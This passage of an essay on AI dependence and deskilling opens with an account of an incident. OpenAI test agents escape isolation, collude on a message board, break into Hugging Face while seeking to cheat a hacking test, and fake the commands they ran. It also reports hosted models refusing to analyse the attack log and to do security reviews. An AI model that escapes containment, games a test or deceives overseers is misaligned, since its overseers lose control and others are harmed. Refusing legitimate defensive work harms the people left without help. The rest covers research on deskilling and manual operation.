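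The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, and had reduced their safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and looked for material related to the test.

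In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given tasks they could not solve honestly, and were looking for a way to cheat.

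Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The company's engineers, whom Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scoring worked. In neither explanation were the agents trying to damage the company. A Hugging Face engineer told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*) that whenever the agents tried a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

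Hugging Face's monitoring software used a language model to sort security alerts, and the company says a combination of those alerts exposed the intrusion. Its staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, which run on a supplier's computers. The suppliers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

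Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini reports that the models refused much of the work but not all of it. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days.

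### Who noticed what, and when

Hugging Face and OpenAI have each given more than one account of how they discovered the attack. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August. The time when Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze of the report that Hugging Face published on 27 July.

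| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its test agents, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their network access, and their activity ends |
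| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack has affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

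Hugging Face first said that its software had connected the alerts. According to noze's summary of the later report, several security tools produced alerts, but nobody raised their priority, so the evidence was not connected during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the software connected the alerts late. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the software had detected something over the weekend and nobody had acted on it in time.

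Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI later identified who was responsible. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July can be misread on this point because it said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. It added that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before the two companies made contact about it (OpenAI, 2026). The August report shows that OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own network, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

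The accounts also differ on two smaller points. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August and dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than the written report does. Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' escape and preparations, while OpenAI dates the break-in from 11 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. In June its monitoring raised an alert, and responders traced it to the right test, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood did not examine how OpenAI handled its investigation. OpenAI also limited them to events between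 26 June and 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the last seven days of that period.

### How much the machines contributed

The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, when the agents carried out 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovered, according to noze. That is about five a minute for 24 hours. If an analyst needed a minute to understand each action, keeping up would have taken five or six analysts working at the same time for the whole day. They would also have needed someone to separate the agents' actions from the site's ordinary traffic. Only a large company could do this by hand for a weekend.

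The same assumption gives a rough check on the company's estimate of the time it saved. At one minute each, 17,000 events would take 283 hours, or about seven working days for a team of five, so "days" is a believable figure for work by hand. But the figure is the company's own estimate, and nobody tested how long the work would take by hand. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* and several news reports repeat the estimate, but all of them rely on the company's disclosure.

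The model may also have made the work more thorough. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. GLM-5.2 helped decode the rest. An experienced analyst might have decoded them too, but until someone did, the company could have unknowingly left three-quarters of the exposed credentials in use.

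Hugging Face lost only one of several kinds of machine help. The hosted models refused to analyse the log, but the company's monitoring software kept working. It is unclear whether the agents were still inside the company's systems at that point, because the disclosure gives no time for the refusals. The team could not have analysed the complete log until the attack was over. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company in the middle of an attack can't have its tools refusing to look at the evidence. This is true, but the disclosure doesn't establish that the refusals let the agents do any further damage.

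In the terms used earlier, Hugging Face replaced one aid with another before its performance had fallen far. A defence by people using only ordinary software would have measured U1, but the company had no reason to try one during an emergency. Some alternatives are automated too. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing detection rules look for behaviour like the agents', but it has not shown that they would have stopped this attack.

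The way the attack ended is also weak evidence on whether people need AI to defeat an AI attack. Hugging Face's security team cut off network access, an old and simple remedy. By then many of the agents had stopped, because their test runs ended early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. An attacker that meant to destroy data and whose agents kept running would have been a much harder test.

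People at OpenAI ended the danger by switching machines off. On 20 July staff stopped the tests and blocked them from running again, and by 25 July they had halted all training and use of the research model. The shutdown came a week too late for Hugging Face, and it was possible only because OpenAI, which owned the attackers, was willing to stop them. Still, if the staff on call had stopped the test on 27 June, they might have prevented the whole attack without any defensive AI.

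### How to measure the difference

A proper comparison would need several security teams of similar skill and an attack in which the organisers knew every step, preferably a live one on a simulated network. The organisers would randomly assign teams to work with a hosted model, a model on their own machines, or no language model. They would measure how long each team took to notice the intruder, shut it out and list what it had taken. They would also have to check the lists, because a quick one that missed half the stolen passwords would leave the attacker a way back in. No team could face the same attack twice, because it would remember the answers.

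The group without a model should include some teams that never use one and others that use one every day but lose it on the morning of the test. If both kinds of team were equally skilled to begin with, the difference between them would show deskilling. The difference between the teams that had just lost their model and those that still had it would show dependence. A few teams in each group might be enough to test for a difference as large as hours versus days, but smaller differences would need many more.

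Hugging Face could still run a small test. It could pick 500 of its 17,000 events at random, ask two analysts who hadn't seen the results to interpret them by hand, and compare their answers with the model's. At a minute an event, each analyst would need a little over eight hours. The test would replace the company's guess about analysis time with a measurement, though it would not show how people cope during an attack.

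### Depending on another machine

Hugging Face depended on AI as much after switching from Claude to GLM-5.2 as it had before. Critics of machine defence argue that anyone who needs an AI for protection from other AIs has only moved their dependence to another machine, which may share the attacker's flaws.

Hugging Face ended up with a defender from a different developer partly by luck, because its staff chose GLM-5.2 without knowing which model had attacked them. If they had sent the log to GPT-5.6 Sol and it had not refused, it would have been analysing the actions of other copies of itself. When a model comes from a different developer, its analysis is probably more independent, though it may still miss some of the same things. Attackers can also download an open-weight defender and practise against it until they find something it fails to detect.

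Wijk and colleagues, a team of three, could not read over a thousand extremely long transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI gave them free credits and unusually high usage limits on its service, so these agents were presumably OpenAI's models too. The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either. The attacking agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command, and had done so at least once in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. All the tampering the investigators saw was on a small scale.

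A model that reads an attacker's log is reading text the attacker wrote. In its August report, OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the reasons the models departed from their assigned tasks. A hostile agent might leave similar messages for the model that later investigates it. I would not assume that GLM-5.2 was immune to such messages, though Hugging Face has not reported any attempt to use them.

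OpenAI recommends using several overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and repair. This is sound advice, and it supports Buterin's preference for many defenders over a single strong one. It also limits what he can claim, because a thousand companies running the same open-weight model would be close to a single defender. The objection leaves room for machine defence, but it shows that at least one safeguard should still work if every AI model fails. Cutting the network connection by hand seems a good candidate.

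### Access for defenders and the cost of a private model

The refusals followed from a deliberate choice. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic released the models again on 30 June and, according to The Stack, said it had set the new safeguards to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Hugging Face ran into the refusals about two weeks later.

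Ordinary preventive work can trigger refusals as well. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the leader of a software team describes asking coding tools built on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of the team's own open-source project. Both refused, one by stopping partway through and the other by trying to switch to a less capable model.

Forlini reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concluded there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. That goes too far, because a hosted model without limits would also help attackers who can't run a large model of their own. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". An attacker and an investigator may submit the same text, so the supplier has to know who is asking. It can check this under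 less pressure before an attack than during one.

OpenAI already had a scheme for this, called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved defenders greater use of its models' security abilities. It brought Hugging Face into the scheme after the attack and invited other defenders to apply. Its announcement did not offer an automatic exemption to companies already under attack. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, objected that defenders need strong tools within hours or minutes, which is too soon for an application process to help (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026). In September, when it announced the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Approval in advance would meet much of Wolf's objection, but only for companies that applied before they needed access, and OpenAI could still withdraw the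 approval.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a capable model before an attack, and to have it ready on their own machines. SANS, which trains security staff, agrees that a local model is sometimes the better choice, although hosted ones are usually stronger. A local model will not help if the attacker has taken over the machines it runs on, so it should run on hardware separate from the network it protects.

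The hardware is expensive for a small organisation but not out of reach. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Hugging Face used a compressed version that stores most of them in four bits each, so it needs roughly 372 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary office computer has. A reader commenting on the disclosure claimed that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers could run the model. Each has 128 gigabytes and cost about $4,000 at launch in 2025, so four would have cost about $16,000. They would probably take much longer than Hugging Face's equipment to process 17,000 events. Wijk and colleagues' larger investigation, by comparison, used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI credits.

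Staff may well cost more than hardware, because someone has to test each new version, keep the machine secure and practise with it. Hugging Face had engineers who work with such models all the time and could switch models during an emergency. The pharmacist's hospital would have to hire people like that or pay an outside firm to keep a model ready, which would make it dependent on a supplier again.

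## Whether human skill survives when machines do the work

A defender who loses one machine may be able to rent or buy another, but if every machine is gone, people must rely on the skills they still have. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they may be able to do much less than their employers expect.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued that engineers automated industrial plants and aircraft partly because they thought human operators were slow and unreliable. But the engineers could automate only the tasks they understood, so they left operators with the rest, including emergencies nobody had foreseen. An operator who once adjusted valves all day now watches a controller adjust them. When the controller fails, the operator has to take over a plant that is already behaving strangely. This takes more skill than the old routine did,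 and the operator has gone months or years without practice.

After machines take over the work, a former expert may handle the controls like a beginner, and people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely use. Watching the machines is also difficult, as laboratory research found that people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

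Bainbridge expected the next generation of plant supervisors to be worse off. The supervisors of her day had run their plants by hand before automation and still had some of that skill, but their successors would never have learned it. Both groups would struggle without the machines. A refresher course might be enough for the older supervisors, but the younger ones would have to learn the job from the beginning.

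A 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi makes a similar argument about people who approve an AI agent's work, according to a summary by Kopalnia Wiedzy, a Polish science news site. Someone checking a long process they did not carry out must first reconstruct it, which can be harder than doing part of the job. After many requests for approval, they become less alert. When a rare, difficult case arrives, they need expert knowledge they have not used for a long time.

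### Doctors with the AI switched off

Few researchers have tested Bainbridge's argument by measuring people's unaided performance both before (U0) and after (U1) they adopt an aid. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI aids mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced an AI aid. The aid came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked without it. Before the aid was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma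 in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The clinics never took the aid away, so these results show how doctors perform when they expect to have it back soon. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that did remove it, following 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

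| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the aid than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that deskilling may fade once the aid is permanently removed. If so, the danger would be in the first weeks after removal.

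The Polish doctors did worse after the aid arrived, even when it was on. U0 is 28.4, A is 25.3 and U1 is 22.4, so deskilling is 6.0 points, dependence is 2.9 and the gain from the aid, A − U0, is minus 3.1. Yet a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that such aids raise detection by 8.1 points. Something other than lost skill may have lowered both later Polish figures. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

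Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors working without AI in the randomised trials may also have been using it on other days. If that made them worse at working without it, the trials have exaggerated how much AI helps.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the Polish results. The clinic with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, which would tend to happen by chance alone. Most of the decline came from five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate among the 14 male doctors fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and no fewer cancers.

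The Norwegian result doesn't prove that skill survives either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a 24% drop in the odds of detection, which would put their detection rate at about 23%, five points below where it started. They also gained nothing from the aid while it was on. Perhaps they took little notice of it, and so had little chance to become reliant on it. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

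Two other studies also found no loss. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors in Japan who did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors with high initial detection rates continued to improve and the others did not change significantly. The study's length again makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of experience. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, examined the later work of six doctors and concluded that learning with AI had improved it, though the sample was very small.

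*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of research on how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. People often cite that study in confident warnings, but a single study with an unexplained fall in aided performance is weak support for them.

### An accounting firm without its software

In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that stopped using software to manage records of its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The staff discovered that they no longer properly understood work the software had been doing for them, though nobody had seen this as a problem while the software was running.

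The case resembles a supplier's withdrawal more closely than anything in the colonoscopy studies does. But the researchers had no test results from before the firm adopted the software, so they could not calculate U0 − U1 and relied on what people told them afterwards. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) cites the case to argue that removing a system does not bring back the abilities it displaced, and that organisations may then lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in human judgement. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also described how the firm recovered, so the case is evidence that lost skill can return when people have to do the work again. An accounting firm can usually survive some slow months while that happens, but a hospital might not have the time.

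### Skill that people never acquire

Two better-controlled experiments measured how well people learned something new, though they are often cited as evidence of deskilling. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, totalling nearly a thousand pupils, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes, some could also ask a chatbot based on GPT-4, and the rest used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. Each of the four 90-minute sessions ended with a test taken without any help.

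Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those with books, but scored 17% lower on the tests. Pupils with the hinting version did 127% better than the book group in practice and about as well on the tests. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot learned less because it did the exercises that would have taught them, but they didn't lose a skill, since they were still learning the material.

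Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), a trial for Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete short tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need to supervise an AI programmer. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

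Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored far better than those who had it write everything. But these subgroups were small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better scorers may have been more interested to begin with. The trial also covered only one session and one quiz, so it does not show what happens to someone who works with the library for a year.

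The Norwegian trainees, by contrast, were no worse at colonoscopy after a period of using AI, possibly because it only pointed things out on the screen. They still had to steer the camera, inspect the bowel and decide what to remove, whereas the chatbot could supply a complete answer.

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026), reports a related mistake by experienced programmers in a 2025 trial by METR, who believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them by 19%. The trial used older tools and measured work done with AI, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect on speed or skill today. But the programmers' mistake is a good reason not to rely on asking employees whether they could manage without AI.

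Rohde is mainly concerned with firms that no longer train beginners. Managers see that AI produces plausible work, conclude that it has replaced the ability behind the work, and hire fewer juniors. The firm then loses the people who would have become its experts. He argues this without new data on how often it happens. If careers last 30 years and a profession with an even spread of ages stops recruiting, half its members will have retired after 15 years.

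### Henrich's model of a shrinking group

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled how a group can lose a skill because it has too few learners. He assumes that everyone in each new generation tries to copy the previous generation's most skilled person. Copying is imperfect, and most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied. A few surpass that person by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A large group is more likely to include such a learner.

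The model has three main quantities. N is the number of learners. α measures how hard the skill is to copy, as the distance by which the most common result falls short of the expert's. β measures how much learners' results vary. Henrich uses a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The change in average skill from one generation to the next follows in four steps:

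1. In a group of N people, the best one is on average β ln N above the group's mean.
2. The next generation copies that person, and its most common result is α lower.
3. Because of the long upper tail, the new mean is higher than the most common result by εβ, where ε ≈ 0.577 (Euler's constant).
4. The new mean minus the old one is therefore β ln N − α + εβ.

Writing Δz̄ for this change gives Henrich's formula:

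Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The group keeps its skill if the change is at least zero. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives the smallest group that can do so:

N = e^(α/β − ε)

If α/β = 7, about 616 people (e^6.423) must practise the skill to keep the average from falling, and each learner has about one chance in 1,100 of surpassing the expert. An easier skill with α/β = 5 needs about 83 people, and a harder one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,550. If only 200 people practise the skill with α/β = 7, the average falls by about 1.1β per generation.

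N is the number of people who learn the skill, so a country of 50 million with 200 practitioners has an N of 200. The figure of 616 is only an example, because nobody has measured α/β for checking prescriptions or any other modern job. Books, recordings and good teachers make copying more accurate, which lowers α and the number of people needed, so a well-taught profession might survive with far fewer than 616 members. The model does support Rohde's worry about juniors, since a firm that keeps a few excellent experts and no learners has an N of zero.

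Henrich's historical example was Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools from earlier periods, and fish bones that suggest the islanders once ate fish and later stopped. Henrich concluded that the isolated population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills. In his model, a group of 4,000 loses a skill only if α/β is more than 8.9, so the explanation works only for skills that are quite hard to copy.

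Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Henrich's assumptions about copying were unrealistic, and that among hunter-gatherers the complexity of tools depends more on the risks of their environment than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological record does not establish that a small population caused the changes. People may stop making a tool because they have found something that suits them better. Henrich and several colleagues replied that the critics had misunderstood the theory and left out evidence for it.

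In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. Larger groups were better at preserving the fishing net design. This supports the mechanism but doesn't settle what happened in Tasmania. The Tasmanian case is therefore a poor basis for predicting how AI will affect a profession, and the formula is more useful as a reminder to count learners as well as experts.

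### The enrichment paradox

A newer model predicts a sudden collapse. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, a preprint from March by three electrical engineers in South Korea, describe people's skill as H, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks they hand to AI as D. Two equations describe how these change over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

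The Greek letters have different meanings from Henrich's. Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. In the first equation, people learn only from the tasks they still do, and learn faster if they already have some skill. A small constant, ε, lets people with no skill start learning. People forget faster when they hand over a larger share of their work. In the second equation, K is the AI's ability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a speed set by γ. They also delegate more when others do, where D̄ is the average share of work handed over and δ is the strength of social pressure.

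When K is below 1, these equations have two stable outcomes, in which people either keep all their skill and delegate nothing or delegate everything and lose their skill. Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.8 while K was below 0.8, was 0.59 at K = 0.85, and fell to 0.16 at K = 0.9. They put the point of steepest decline, which they call K*, at about 0.85.

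This threshold depends on people's initial skill (H) and how much they already delegate (D). Delegation initially grows if γ(K − H) + δD is positive. Park and colleagues set both γ and δ at 0.5, and their simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their work. If K = 0.9, the sum is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, so delegation grows. For people who start with full skill and delegate 5%, the sum is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.025, so delegation shrinks. The same AI could therefore push one profession towards collapse but not another. Park and colleagues also say that K* is lower when AI can do a wider range of tasks, but neither equation includes that range.

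The paper says skill recovers far more slowly than it is lost, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice. But its recovery times are inconsistent. The supplement gives about 2,000 units of time to get from no skill to half, while the main text gives 28 to 78 units depending on ε. Solving the first equation with the paper's standard values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and no delegation) gives about 92 units. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, although in the equation it speeds up as skill returns.

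A direct comparison weakens the claim further. At the model's standard forgetting rate of 0.03, people who delegate everything take 92 time units to fall from a skill of 0.8 to 0.05. If they then lose the AI and have to do all the work themselves, they take 82 units to recover. In this model, people stay dependent because they keep choosing the AI while it is available, and removing it ends that choice. The equations therefore give little reason to expect permanent helplessness after a shutdown. But if the units are weeks, recovery would take 82 weeks, and a hospital can't wait that long to check its prescriptions again.

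Park and colleagues calculate each field's forgetting rate from just one figure. For colonoscopy, they use the Polish relative decline of 21% over 12 weeks to get a rate of −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or about 0.02 a week. A curve with one adjustable number can always be made to fit one data point, so the match doesn't test the model, as they acknowledge. The same calculation would give a rate near zero for Norway's experienced doctors and a negative rate for its trainees.

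Park and colleagues also misinterpret the evidence from mathematics and aviation. In mathematics, they treat a 17% gap between groups of pupils as a decline in individuals. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill, but many pilots could have failed after falling only slightly below the pass mark. They also cite "Flying the needles: flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots" to support the claim that pilots retain their motor skills well.

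Park and colleagues' largest test uses international mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their first equation closely fits these 102 results, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. But internet use is not the same as AI use, and many other things changed in schools over that period. The test also leaves out the second equation, which produces the threshold, K*. Park and colleagues fairly describe K* as a "model-derived hypothesis".

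They nevertheless estimate K for real models by averaging scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law, relative to human scores. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, and later models scored 0.94 or more. If exam scores were a good measure of K, many professions would have been above the threshold for more than three years. Employers could check for the predicted collapse by testing their staff without AI.

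### Regular practice and retained experts

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in every shift. She suspected that managers would find this laughable, in which case they would have to provide simulators. But engineers can't simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so simulators should teach general strategies as well as particular responses. She added that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

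In the simulations by Park and colleagues, which all use the same doubtful equations, regular practice helps a good deal. When K is 0.9, people who must do 20% of their tasks without AI end up with a skill of 0.305, compared with 0.159 for people with no such requirement. This is the "92% more capability" in the paper's summary, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. At 40% practice, skill reaches 0.528. Random AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to do the work. If the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, skill rises from 0.127 to 0.346.

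Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Those who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying did better.

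In "Flying the needles" (2016), which Park and colleagues misreport, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings each month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. This is good evidence that experience alone won't preserve a skill, but weaker evidence that a practice programme would, because the pilots weren't randomly assigned to their routes.

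The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airlines have pilots fly manually more often when the workload is low. Park and colleagues present this as a precedent for other professions, but they cite no measurement of whether pilots flew better as a result.

In the three months after AI arrived at the Polish clinics, doctors did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. That is more than twice as much unaided practice as Park and colleagues recommend, yet detection without AI still fell. Either practising on nearly half of all patients was not enough to maintain the skill, or much of the fall had some other cause. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to different amounts of unaided work could help settle this, and Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised trials. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose a smaller step, requiring people to state their reasons before approving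 an agent's work, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy. That would exercise their judgement but would not maintain their skill at the task itself.

Practicing by hand also reduces output more where the machine is more useful. Suppose the pharmacist's hospital has five pharmacists who work at her speed, filling 200 prescriptions an hour with software and 40 without. If all of them work by hand one day in five, their average output falls from 1,000 an hour to 840. The output is the same if one pharmacist always works by hand and the others always use the software (4 × 200 + 40 = 840).

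If one day of practice a week is enough to keep every pharmacist at 40 checks an hour, five of them can check 200 an hour when the software fails. One permanent expert and four rusty colleagues at 25 can check only 140, or 100 if the expert is on holiday. A permanent expert makes more sense for a skill too difficult to maintain with occasional practice, especially if that person also teaches. Under either plan, the hospital loses more than three-quarters of its usual output.

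A hospital could instead call back retired pharmacists, as some plant operators have done with their former staff, but this would work only while people who did the job before the software arrived are still fit to return.

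## Whether essential services can be run by hand

Retired experts can help a plant only if it still has equipment they can operate by hand and the information they need to run it. For example, a power company needs switches that people can move without a computer, and a factory needs to know what its customers have ordered. Several organisations have suddenly lost control of their automation in the past decade or so, and most found some way to keep working by hand.

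### Ukraine's power companies in 2015

On 23 December 2015 attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian companies that distribute electricity and opened the breakers, large switches that stop the current, at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE (2025), a US programme on the security of industrial control systems. At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were out for three hours from about 3.35 pm, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

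The control software was still infected, so the companies could not use it to close the breakers again. Their crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reports that every customer had power again within three to six hours.

The companies took far longer to restore their automation. Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack* summarises a study by the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. The study found that operators remained constrained for "a substantial period of time". The summary doesn't specify how many weeks, but all the affected companies were still running under constraints two months after the attack, according to a US government alert of 25 February 2016.

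Running substations by hand takes a lot of people. Keeping one person at a substation day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. Fifty substations would need about 210 people, and a thousand would need 4,200. The Ukrainian companies needed fewer because they staffed only the substations that required it.

The crews also had a working supply to reconnect customers to, because the attack hit local distribution while the power stations and the national transmission network kept running with their own automation. Closing a breaker by hand restores power only if the line feeding it is live. After a national blackout, engineers would first have to restart power stations, many of which need outside electricity to start, and then reconnect customers in small steps to keep supply and demand in balance.

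### Norsk Hydro in 2019

On 19 March 2019, a ransomware attack locked about 35,000 employees of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, out of its computer network and forced it to close several plants in Europe and the United States, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Hydro refused to pay to have its files unlocked and rebuilt its systems from back-ups.

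Hydro says four of its five business areas produced close to normal, though only with "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames, suffered most. According to BTW Media's account of Hydro's notices from the first day, the Norwegian smelters were running with more manual work, while Extruded Solutions and the rolling mills had temporary stoppages because they had lost contact with their production systems.

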